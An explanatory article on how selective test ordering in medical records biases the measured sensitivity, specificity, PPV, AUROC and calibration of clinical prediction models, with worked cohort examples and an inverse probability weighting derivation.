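# Measuring the performance of clinical prediction models from medical records when the reasons for ordering tests are not all recorded

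## How medical records supply the answers a model is tested against

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop it within some period. Some models are regression formulas with a few terms, while others are neural networks that take a whole electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, as input. Hospitals use them to help decide whom to test, refer and monitor. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate more extensively whenever the estimate is at least 10% accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a cancer patient needed.

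Since a poor model can harm patients, someone has to compare its predictions with the truth before a hospital relies on it. This is usually done with old records, in a retrospective evaluation. The electronic medical record (EMR), the hospital's digital record of each patient's diagnoses, orders, results, drugs and notes, already covers thousands of past patients, so the evaluation takes little more than an analyst's time. Prospective evaluations, which follow new patients, are rare. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of sepsis models for intensive care. Only three had prospective evidence, and only 27 reported an external validation, meaning a test on patients from another place, period or setting.

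Old records, however, contain the true answer only for patients whom a clinician chose to test. If the clinician's reasons for testing were related to the disease but were not recorded, the same records are compatible with many different values of the model's performance.

### Running an evaluation on old records

In a typical example, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022, *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*) set out to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal, so that clinicians could skip tests with predictable results. From Stanford's records they sampled 10,000 orders a year, from 2015 to 2020, for each of three tests: haematocrit, sodium, and troponin I, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. They trained the models on orders from 2015 to 2018, used those from 2019 to choose among versions of each model, and kept those from 2020 for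 the evaluation. For each order, they gave the model only the diagnoses, recent drugs, procedures and laboratory values recorded before the clinician placed it. They then compared the model's score with the test result.

X is everything recorded about the patient at the time of prediction, and h(X) is the model's score, which may use only some of X. The true disease status, Y, is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest. The label is the value of Y that the evaluator can look up, such as a test result. S is 1 if the patient had the test that reveals Y, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator has X and h(X) for every patient, but has Y only for patients with S = 1.

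To turn a score into a decision, the hospital picks a threshold t, and the model flags patients with h(X) ≥ t. Five measures will recur:

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, P(h(X) ≥ t | Y = 1).
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, P(h(X) < t | Y = 0).
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, P(Y = 1 | h(X) ≥ t).
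- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot separate the groups and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the outcome: of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the disease.

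AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, while calibration depends on the probabilities it gives them. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUROC at 0.91, although even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then have a predicted risk below the 10% threshold.

### Why a result exists only if someone ordered the test

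A blood culture can show bacteria growing in a patient's blood only after someone draws a sample and has it incubated, and a coronary angiogram can show a narrowed heart artery only after a cardiologist threads a catheter to the heart and injects dye. The same is true of routine laboratory tests. As Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) note in *Biases in electronic health record data*, nobody will know that a patient has a raised white blood cell count unless a physician orders the count.

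An untested patient has no result in the EMR, which is not the same as a negative result. An evaluator who counts untested patients as healthy is making up their labels, and one who drops them changes the group of patients under study. The underlying process is called label selection, in which a decision, here whether to test, determines which patients' labels are observed. Computer scientists also use the term "selective labels", and diagnostic researchers use "partial verification".

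ADNEX largely avoids the problem because its intended patients are women already scheduled for surgery, which yields tissue for a pathologist to examine. Most models do not have this advantage. A model meant to help decide whom to test must score many people who will never have the test.

### Tested patients, ordered tests and everyone the model scores

Three groups of patients are easy to confuse. The deployment population is all patients for whom the model would make a prediction in use. A smaller group has an order for the test in the record. An even smaller group has a result, because some orders do not produce one. For example, the patient may go home before the blood draw, another clinician may cancel a duplicate order, or the sample may clot.

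Suppose a hypothetical emergency department sees 1,000 feverish patients, and a model flags those likely to have a bloodstream infection. Clinicians order a blood culture for 250 of the 1,000, and the laboratory returns a result for 200. For simplicity, assume the culture is always correct.

| Population | Patients | Infected | Infected and flagged | Uninfected and flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
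|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a culture result | 200 | 40 | 32 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Patients with a culture order | 250 | 44 | 34 | 74 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Everyone the model scores | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 158 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

Every row is correct for its own population, and the model and threshold are the same throughout. A hospital that used the 0.80 in the top row to predict that the model would catch four in five infections among its feverish patients would overestimate its performance, and could not discover the mistake from the record. The evaluator can complete only the top row. For the others, she knows how many patients the model flagged, but not how many of those had an infection.

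Corbin and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation. They gave the model each artificial patient's exact probability of disease, so no other model with the same inputs could do better. The same model had an AUROC of 0.84 in the full population, 0.68 among patients selected because their risk was close to 50%, who are hard to rank, and 0.91 among patients selected because their risk was far from 50%.

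The relevant population depends on how the hospital plans to use the model. The Stanford models were meant to suggest canceling a test when a clinician orders it, so their deployment population is the patients with an order. Once clinicians start to follow the suggestions, the patients who are tested become a shrinking share of that population. If the hospital used the same models to propose tests that clinicians had not considered, the deployment population would be far larger, and an evaluation on past orders would leave most of it out.

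The target can also be a model's performance at a hospital other than the one where it was trained. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) defines the target risk as the model's average loss over patients at the hospital where it will be used, where loss is a penalty based on how far each prediction misses. The target risk exists even if nobody can compute it, and an evaluator has to specify it before she can ask whether her data are enough to estimate it.

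### What goes into an order

Some reasons for ordering a test are in the record. In an emergency department, age, abnormal vital signs, chronic illness and arrival by ambulance all make a laboratory test more likely, and a clerk or nurse writes all of them down. Other reasons mostly go unrecorded. A patient may look grey or wince when he turns over, or his daughter may say that he has not been himself. A physician who has treated a hundred people with the same complaint may be worried by something about this one. Some patients also decline a test that a doctor offers.

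Local habit also affects when tests are done. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospital staff routinely collect blood and urine early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later, whereas a sample taken at an odd hour more often follows a worrying sign. Capacity matters too, because the catheter laboratory may be full or a test may be unavailable at weekends. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026), which studies heart attack diagnosis, groups the influences on testing into patient characteristics, clinician judgement and available resources.

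Unrecorded information, written U, biases the evaluation when it influences both the decision to test and the outcome. This is called unmeasured confounding. The daughter's remark is an example, since it prompts the culture and also makes infection more likely. Other unrecorded reasons are harmless. If a patient misses an angiogram only because the laboratory was full, and crowding is unrelated to the state of her arteries, the omission is effectively random.

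An evaluator can adjust for information that influenced testing if it is in the medical record, even if the model never receives it. For example, a model may use only the ECG, while the clinician deciding whether to order an angiogram also looks at troponin. Troponin is in the EMR, so the evaluator can include it in X, the set of variables used for adjustment, and compare tested and untested patients with similar values. Inverse probability weighting, which counts each tested patient as one divided by the probability that a patient with the same X is tested, can use any variable in X, whether or not the model uses it. But if the clinician also ordered the angiogram because the patient's face looked grey, and nobody recorded that, the weighting cannot adjust for it.

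Free-text notes fall between recorded and unrecorded reasons for testing. A physician may well type "looks unwell", but an analyst who uses only coded fields will miss it. To be usable, the note must also have been written before the decision to test, because a later one may reflect the result.

Three more symbols make this precise. Let e(x) be the probability of testing for patients with recorded covariates X = x, and let μ1(x) and μ0(x) be the disease probabilities among the tested and the untested patients with those covariates. The risk for all patients of that kind is then

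P(Y = 1 | X = x) = e(x) μ1(x) + (1 − e(x)) μ0(x).

Records supply e(x) and μ1(x) but not μ0(x), because μ0(x) concerns patients without labels. An evaluator can assume that μ0(x) and μ1(x) are equal, which is called ignorability. Ulichney and Coston rely on a version of this assumption but note that evaluators cannot test it directly with the observable data.

### How much judgement an order carries

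If clinicians ordered tests based only on facts already in the record, ignorability would be easy to accept. Agniel and colleagues studied how much can be learned about a patient from the existence and timing of a test order. They included all 669,452 patients who had at least one encounter at two large Boston hospitals over a year in 2005 and 2006, excluding those over 89 or of unknown age or sex. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they measured how well it predicted three-year survival.

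The first experiment left out the test results and used only each patient's age, sex and race and whether a given test was in the record. Having the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test had higher odds of death. For example, the odds of death were 1.45 times as high among patients who had a white cell count.

Next they compared how well a result's value and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. When they used pairs of consecutive tests, value or timing improved on age, sex and race for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor in 118 of those (68%). With white cell counts, for example, 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at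 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Survival was lower in the 4 am group because doctors mostly see sick people in the middle of the night.

These models were deliberately crude. They adjusted for age, sex and race but not for diagnoses, drugs or anything else in the EMR, and some of the signal in an order surely duplicates that information. Separating inpatients from other patients, which any analyst could do, explained part of the effect of the hour at which a test was ordered. Agniel and colleagues believe that a 4 am order reflects the physician's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which are "usually not explicitly coded elsewhere". Their interpretation is plausible, but the study did not measure how much of the signal would remain after a full adjustment.

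Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, also found that sicker patients have more data in their records. Among 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic, those in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical health, who are severely ill, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. An evaluator who includes only patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker patients.

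*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger example, an early version of the sepsis warning model sold by the records company Epic. Its AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. Some of the drop may have occurred because the exclusion changed which patients and hours were evaluated. A newer version of the model lost only about 0.02 in a similar comparison.

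### From orders as predictors to orders as the gateway to labels

All of this concerns orders as predictors of what will happen to a patient. But the order for the test that reveals Y also determines whether the patient enters the evaluation. If ordering a white cell count helps predict who will die, ordering a blood culture very probably helps predict who has an infection. In that case, μ1(x) and μ0(x) differ unless X captures the clinician's reasons for ordering the culture.

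An analyst can recover part of the clinician's judgement by adding other orders to X. A chest X-ray and a lactate test ordered an hour before the culture are good evidence that somebody was worried. The culture order doesn't help, because every patient with a label has one.

Tested patients are probably sicker than untested ones in most cases, but not always. 22 of the Boston tests were associated with better survival, including cholesterol and prostate tests done at routine check-ups. A cardiologist may also decide against an angiogram because a patient is so frail and ill.

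Test orders play both roles at once in a model deployed in Switzerland. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a protocol for recording every prediction that a medical model makes in use. One pilot followed BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit of Bern's University Hospital. It covered 212 patients over 114 days. Lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Among predictions made within eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate measurement was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

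Noori and colleagues conclude that the model partly relies on a recent laboratory order as a sign of clinical concern. The comparison involves different patients and different hours, so some of the drop may reflect how ill the patients appeared. Still, all of them were about to deteriorate, and a score of 0.01 would have reassured anyone who saw it. Lactate testing was also more frequent in the four hours after an alarm than in comparable periods without one (74% against 60%). Clinicians may have been responding to the alarm, or may have noticed the same decline independently. If they were responding to the alarm, the model affected which labels would be available for its next evaluation.

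BEACON's developers looked for this weakness in old records before deployment and reported only a minor effect. They excluded as "ambiguous" every time point that lacked a lactate or blood pressure measurement, both of which are used to define circulatory failure. This removed the hours in which laboratory data become out of date.

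## How selective testing distorts each measure of performance

How far an evaluation on tested patients goes wrong depends on what the decision to test depended on. Statisticians who study missing data distinguish three kinds of selection, and Corbin and colleagues apply the same terms to missing labels:

- Selection is completely at random if every patient has the same chance of a test, so that P(S = 1 | X, Y) is a constant.
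- Selection is at random if the chance depends only on the recorded covariates, so that P(S = 1 | X, Y) = e(X).
- Selection is not at random if diseased and healthy patients with the same recorded covariates have different chances of a test.

Selection at random is the ignorability assumption, μ1(x) = μ0(x). The name can mislead, because testing that meets this assumption can still follow strict rules. For example, if a clinician considers only age and orders troponin for nine in ten patients over 60 and one in ten younger patients, selection is at random as long as X includes age.

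Selection is not at random when there is unmeasured confounding, even though the clinician does not know who is ill. Whether selection is at random depends on which variables the evaluator includes in X. If cardiologists choose patients for angiography by their ECG and troponin, selection is at random when X includes both, but not when it includes only the ECG.

### Verification bias in diagnostic research

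Diagnostic researchers have written about this problem since the 1970s. They compare an index test, such as an exercise ECG, with a reference standard that settles who has the disease, such as an angiogram, but often only some patients receive the reference standard. The resulting error is called "work-up bias" or "verification bias". Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, traces the first name to David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein in 1978 and the second to Colin Begg and Robert Greenes in 1983. The same argument applies when a prediction model's flag replaces the index test.

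There are often good reasons not to verify every patient's diagnosis. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes several cases. When a scan for distant spread of oesophageal cancer shows a suspicious spot, doctors can biopsy it, but when the scan is clear they have no site to biopsy. Angiography for a clot in the lung is risky enough that doctors now consider it unethical in low-risk patients. In a prostate cancer study, however, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for a biopsy, and 54 of those 145 never had one, for unknown reasons.

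Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* lists several reviews of published studies. Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and a third found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. These counts are old and concern diagnostic tests, so they don't show how common the error is in evaluations of prediction models. A prospective study can set its rule for verification in advance, whereas an evaluator using old records has to work with the testing decisions clinicians already made. In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Study, for instance, doctors recommended a biopsy only if a blood marker exceeded 4.0 ng/ml or a rectal examination was abnormal.

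### A cohort of 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical cohort, a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 200 of them, of whom 100 have the disease. Of the 800 unflagged patients, 40 have the disease. Clinicians test 80% of the flagged patients and 10% of the unflagged ones, choosing at random within each group, and the test is always correct.

| Group | Diseased | Healthy | Diseased and tested | Healthy and tested |
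|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Unflagged | 40 | 760 | 4 | 76 |
| All | 140 | 860 | 84 | 156 |

The model flags 100 of the 140 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 71.4%, and leaves 760 of the 860 healthy patients unflagged, a specificity of 88.4%. An evaluator who keeps only the tested patients finds a sensitivity of 80/84, or 95.2%, and a specificity of 76/156, or 48.7%. She would wrongly conclude that the model misses almost no diseased patients and raises a false alarm for about half of all healthy ones.

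Sensitivity rises because clinicians rarely test the diseased patients whom the model missed. In the whole cohort, the ratio of flagged to unflagged patients among the diseased is 100 to 40, or 2.5. Clinicians test flagged patients eight times as often, so among tested diseased patients the ratio is 2.5 × 8 = 20, and sensitivity is 20/21, or 95.2%. Specificity falls because clinicians also rarely test the healthy patients whom the model did not flag. The ratio of unflagged to flagged patients among the healthy is 7.6 in the whole cohort and 7.6 / 8 = 0.95 among those tested. Only the ratio of the two testing rates matters, so if clinicians tested 8% of flagged patients and 1% of unflagged ones, the evaluator would expect the same sensitivity and specificity from a tenth of the tests.

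The positive predictive value is 50% among both the tested flagged patients and all flagged patients, because those tested are a random sample of the flagged group. The tested unflagged patients are also a random sample of their group, so the apparent risk among unflagged patients is correct. Of the 80 tested, 4 (5%) have the disease, the same proportion as in the whole unflagged group.

If the flag is treated as a score with two values and ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.80 in the full cohort and 0.72 among tested patients. Selective testing can therefore make a model's AUROC look worse while making its sensitivity look much better. Alonzo describes the same pattern for continuous tests, where testing high scorers more often can raise the estimated sensitivity and false positive rate at every threshold and lower the estimated AUROC.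 He notes that other patterns of testing, or a test of different accuracy, can cause AUROC to be overestimated.

Distortions of this size also occur in real data. In a study that Alonzo reanalyses, 487 patients came to an emergency room with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under strain. Of those with a positive result, 62.5% then had an angiogram, compared with 6.9% of those with a negative result. Among the 78 patients who had an angiogram, the echocardiogram's sensitivity was 74.1% and its specificity was 65.0%. Begg and Greenes' correction, which assumes that testing depended only on the echocardiogram result, gives a sensitivity of 24.0% and a specificity of 94.4%.

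The corrected sensitivity may be too low. Of the 28 patients who had an angiogram despite a negative echocardiogram, 15 had coronary disease. The correction assumes that disease was just as common among the 379 patients with a negative echocardiogram and no angiogram. It was presumably rarer among them, because a doctor who orders an invasive procedure after a normal result probably has another reason for concern.

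*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives a larger example. Of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan called SPECT, only 471 had an angiogram, and 427 of those had a positive scan. The uncorrected sensitivity is 97.5% and the specificity 14.4%. The scan appears to be positive for nearly everyone because clinicians sent few patients with a negative scan for an angiogram.

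### Counting the untested as healthy

Many developers keep the untested patients and label them negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, cite models of sepsis and of infections caught in hospital as examples. Developers usually justify this by noting that a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction who get tested. The concern is fair, but, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* also points out, an untested patient's negative label may mean only that nobody checked for the condition.

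In the example cohort, the shortcut turns 760 untested patients into healthy ones, although 56 of them have the disease.

| Measure | All 1,000, true status | 240 tested patients | All 1,000, untested counted as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 48.7% | 86.9% |
| PPV | 50.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Share with the disease | 14.0% | 35.0% | 8.4% |
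| AUROC of the flag | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Sensitivity is still 95.2% because it uses only patients with a positive label, and with an accurate test, all of these patients were tested. Adding any number of untested patients to the healthy group cannot change it.

Counting untested patients as healthy gives a specificity close to the true value, because most of them are healthy. This makes it more dangerous than dropping untested patients. Dropping them gives a specificity of 49%, which would make most readers suspicious, whereas counting them as healthy gives a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 87% and an AUROC of 0.91, which look like the results of a very good model. The model missed 40 diseased patients, but 36 of them had no test, so the evaluator counted those 36 as correct decisions.

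PPV is now biased too, falling to 40% because 20 of the diseased patients in the flagged group had no test. Among unflagged patients, the apparent risk is 0.5%, a tenth of the true 5%. A model trained on such labels learns e(x)μ1(x), the probability that a patient is tested and tests positive. If the evaluator then checks its calibration against labels of the same kind, the model can appear perfectly calibrated while giving unflagged patients a tenth of their true risk.

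### Unequal testing across patient groups

Clinicians do not test every group of patients in the same way, so the distortion can differ between groups. Suppose a second group of 1,000 patients has the same diseases and the same flags as the example cohort, but clinicians test 40% of its unflagged patients instead of 10%. Among the tested, 80 flagged and 16 unflagged patients have the disease, so the sensitivity appears to be 83.3%. The model works equally well in both groups, but an evaluator comparing them would report worse performance in the second, because clinicians there found more of the patients the model had missed.

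Chang and colleagues studied what happens when developers also train on such labels. They call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and use "undertesting" for a lower rate among patients of equal risk. Their simulations have two groups of equal size, and ten covariates fully determine who is ill, so a perfect ranking is possible. The researchers label untested patients negative, train a model on these labels, and check it against the simulated true disease status.

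If two groups have the same covariates and the same relation between covariates and disease, undertesting one is not expected to make the model perform differently between them, because the model cannot distinguish them. It may still perform poorly for both. If one group is at higher risk, undertesting that group widens the gap in AUROC as more of its diseased patients go unlabelled. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect, with a gap of at most 0.01, because fewer of its patients have the disease. Gaps also appeared when the same covariates implied different risks in the two groups and clinicians used a testing rule that did not fit both.

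The simulations leave out unmeasured confounding, and the theory behind them holds only if clinicians test according to a threshold on the patient's risk, whereas real clinicians are less consistent. The gaps are visible only because the simulations contain every patient's true status, so an evaluator who used the same incomplete labels for the test set could miss them.

Unequal testing is easy to find. Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital that many developers use. Black patients were significantly less likely to have blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays and two other tests.

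Much of that difference may reflect age and the reason for the visit. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched emergency visits on age, sex, main complaint and the triage nurse's urgency score. At the Boston hospital, matching reduced the difference in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients were still slightly more likely to have blood cultures (10.3% against 9.5%), but Black patients were more likely to have troponin tests (19.3% against 17.2%). These gaps are small, but the distortion of sensitivity depends on how often diseased patients are tested when the model flags them and when it doesn't. Those rates can differ considerably between two groups with nearly the same overall testing rate.

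### Five simulated ways of choosing whom to test

In the example cohort clinicians respond only to the flag. The simulation by Corbin and colleagues, in which the model knows each patient's exact risk, covers five ways of choosing whom to test, with 10,000 patients in each. The sum of two features determines a patient's risk, and the model flags patients with a risk of at least 50%. Only the rule for testing changes between scenarios:

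- Every patient has a 50% chance of a test.
- Patients with a risk near 50%, the hard cases, are more likely to have a test.
- Patients with a risk far from 50%, the easy cases, are more likely to have a test.
- All healthy patients have a test, and diseased patients have a 50% chance of one.
- All diseased patients have a test, and healthy patients have a 50% chance of one.

The table gives each measure as an evaluator would compute it from the tested patients alone.

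| Measure | Full population | Random half | Hard cases favoured | Easy cases favoured | Healthy favoured | Diseased favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
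| Calibration | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Risks look too high | Risks look too low |

Testing a random half of the patients makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them. When testing depends on the features, every measure in the table except calibration changes, and an evaluator could judge the same model mediocre or excellent. When testing depends on the disease, calibration and PPV change, but sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not.

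In the full population, about three flagged patients have the disease for each one who is healthy. If half the diseased patients have no test, the ratio drops to 1.5 to 1 and PPV to about 0.6. If half the healthy ones have no test instead, the ratio rises to 6 to 1 and PPV to 0.86.

Accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common the disease is. It was as stable as sensitivity in the last two columns only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal at this threshold, a coincidence that Corbin and colleagues warn about. In the example cohort, where the two differ, accuracy is 86% among all patients and 65% among those tested.

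### Why calibration survives selection on the model's inputs

Suppose testing depends only on the model's inputs. Then, among patients with the same inputs x, tested and untested patients have the same risk:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

If the model's prediction h(x) equals this risk, then 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the disease, whichever of them the clinicians test. Selective testing can still change the AUROC, because it also depends on how many patients there are at each level of risk. If a clinic tests only people with risks between 40% and 60%, the AUROC will be low because their risks are so similar.

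The argument that selective testing leaves the calibration curve unchanged holds only if the model is correct or clinicians choose whom to test by the score alone. If they choose by the score alone, tested patients with a given score are a random sample of everyone with that score, so even a bad model's calibration curve, which plots the observed frequency of disease against the predicted risk, is the same among tested patients as among all patients. Corbin and colleagues' simulation meets both conditions, but few hospitals will meet either. In the simulation, the model is exact, and the sum that determines whether a patient counts as hard or easy also determines the score.

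For example, a model that uses only the ECG might give 200 patients a risk of 20%. Half of them have raised troponin and a true risk of 30%, and the other half have normal troponin and a true risk of 10%. The model is calibrated for these patients, because 40 of the 200 are expected to have the disease. If clinicians test 60 of the patients with raised troponin and 20 of the others, the expected number with the disease among those 80 is 18 + 2 = 20, or 25%. An evaluator who looks only at the tested patients would wrongly conclude that the model underestimates risk.

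Troponin is in the record, so selection here is still at random, but calibration is distorted because the clinicians used a variable that the model did not. The same happens with a misspecified model, such as one that gives troponin too little weight, whenever patients with equal scores have different risks and clinicians test the riskier ones more often. Selective testing can change the average error even when it doesn't affect the calibration curve. If a model is accurate for low-risk patients but overestimates risk for high-risk ones, testing mostly high-risk patients makes its average overestimate look larger than it is.

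PPV is like a coarse measure of calibration, since it is the frequency of disease among everyone above the threshold. According to de Groot and colleagues, predictive values are unbiased if verification depends only on the index test result, but not if it also depends on other information about the patient. This explains why PPV stayed at 50% in the example cohort but fell from 75% to 63% in the simulation where clinicians favoured hard cases. Among flagged patients, those clinicians preferred to test the ones just over the threshold, who were less likely to be ill than the rest.

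### Why sensitivity, specificity and AUROC survive selection on disease alone

Sensitivity describes only diseased patients, so it can change only if testing favours some diseased patients over others. For any way of choosing whom to test,

sensitivity among the tested = true sensitivity × P(S = 1 | flagged, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | Y = 1).

If testing depends only on whether a patient has the disease, flagged and unflagged patients with the disease are equally likely to be tested, so the fraction equals 1 and sensitivity is correct. Flagged and unflagged healthy patients are also equally likely to be tested, so specificity is correct. Both are correct at every threshold, so the AUROC is too.

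This kind of selection always distorts measured calibration. If diseased patients are half as likely to be tested as healthy ones, the odds of disease among the tested are half the true odds at every value of x. For example, patients with a true risk of 20% have odds of 1 to 4. Among those tested, the odds are 1 to 8, a risk of 11%, so a perfect model, which predicts 20%, appears to overestimate risk. Corbin and colleagues add that a model fitted to the tested patients might have a good calibration plot but give wrong predictions for the full population.

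It is hard to think of a clinic that selects patients for testing by disease status alone. Researchers can do so in a case-control study, for example by enrolling every known case and a random tenth of the healthy people, because they already know who is ill. A clinician deciding whether to order a test has only signs of the disease to go on, and a good model uses many of the same signs.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) examines shifts between care settings and offers a possible reason to still trust AUROC for diagnostic models. A disease causes its symptoms, so if a hospital differs from a general practice only in how common the disease is, patients with the disease have the same symptoms in both places. The AUROC of a model that predicts disease from symptoms should then carry over, but its calibration should not. For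 prognosis, where present characteristics cause a later outcome, van Amsterdam expects calibration to carry over and AUROC to change.

Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, concerned diagnosis.

The argument about differences between hospitals does not extend to the choice of whom to test within one hospital. Clinicians make that choice by looking at symptoms, so the symptoms of tested patients with the disease are not typical of the disease. Van Amsterdam's own framework implies that calibration and AUROC may both change when there is a shift in the distribution of a variable that influences both the model's inputs and the outcome.

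### When testing depends on both the covariates and the disease

An evaluator cannot count on both protections at once. If testing depends only on the inputs x, the chance of a test is a function e(x). If it also depends only on the disease, the chance is one number for all diseased patients and another for all healthy ones. As long as patients with any given x may be either diseased or healthy, both conditions can hold only if e(x) is the same for everybody, meaning that patients are selected for testing completely at random.

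Neither description fits ordinary practice. A cardiologist deciding whether to order an angiogram considers the ECG, which the model also uses, and symptoms and blood results, which it may not. Schubert and colleagues base their account of heart attack diagnosis on this combination. When clinicians use both kinds of information, they test some kinds of patients more than others, and within each kind they test patients with the disease more often than those without it.

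In this version of the example cohort, clinicians choose whom to test partly on the basis of something that is not in the records. There are still 1,000 patients, and the clinicians still test 160 in the flagged group and 80 in the unflagged group. In the flagged group, they test 90 of the 100 diseased patients and 70 of the 100 healthy ones. In the unflagged group, they test 12 of the 40 diseased patients and 68 of the 760 healthy ones.

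| Measure | True value | Tested at random within each group | Tested partly on unrecorded signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.4% | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 48.7% | 49.3% |
| PPV | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Disease among the unflagged | 5.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

PPV and the risk among unflagged patients were correct in the simpler version, but both are now too high. The apparent risk among unflagged patients is three times its true value. Sensitivity is closer to the truth than before, because the clinicians' better judgement led them to test more of the patients the model had missed.

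Selective testing can make sensitivity look too low as well as too high. Suppose clinicians often treat a model's flag as conclusive and reserve testing for patients who worry them for other reasons. Among patients with the disease, they might test 50 of the 100 who were flagged and 30 of the 40 who were not. An evaluator who counts only tested patients would then calculate a sensitivity of 50/80, or 62.5%, although the model flags 100/140, or 71.4%, of patients with the disease.

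## Reweighting the tested patients, and the conditions it needs

An evaluator who kept only the tested patients in the example cohort found a sensitivity of 95.2%, but the true figure is 71.4%. She can correct this using the testing rates in the record, where clinicians tested 80% of the flagged patients and 10% of the unflagged ones. Each tested flagged patient then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each tested unflagged patient as 1/0.1 = 10. The 80 tested patients who were flagged and had the disease count as 80/0.8 = 100, and the 4 who were unflagged and had it count as 4/0.1 = 40, so sensitivity is 100/140, or 71.4%. The same weights give 80/0.8 = 100 flagged and 76/0.1 = 760 unflagged patients without the disease, so specificity is 760/860, or 88.4%, which is also the true value.

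This is inverse probability weighting (IPW). Alonzo traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson on sampling from a finite population. Survey researchers know each person's probability of selection because they choose whom to sample, but an evaluator using medical records has to estimate each patient's probability of being tested from what clinicians did.

### The derivation, line by line

Let m be any quantity that depends on a patient's score and true disease status, such as 1 if the model classified the patient correctly and 0 if it did not. The evaluator wants E[m], its average over the deployment population, but can compute m only for tested patients. She therefore averages S × m / e(X), which is zero for an untested patient and m divided by the probability of testing for a tested one:

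(1) E[S m / e(X)] = E[ E(S m | X) / e(X) ]

(2) = E[ e(X) E(m | X, S = 1) / e(X) ]

(3) = E[ E(m | X, S = 1) ]

(4) = E[ E(m | X) ]

(5) = E[m]

Line 1 averages within each group of patients who have the same recorded covariates, then across the groups. Line 2 splits the within-group average into the share of patients who are tested, e(X), and the average of m among the tested patients.

Cancelling e(X) in line 3 requires positivity, which means that every kind of patient in the deployment population must have some chance of being tested. If clinicians never test patients over 90, no tested patient can represent them, and the weighted average excludes them however large the other weights are.

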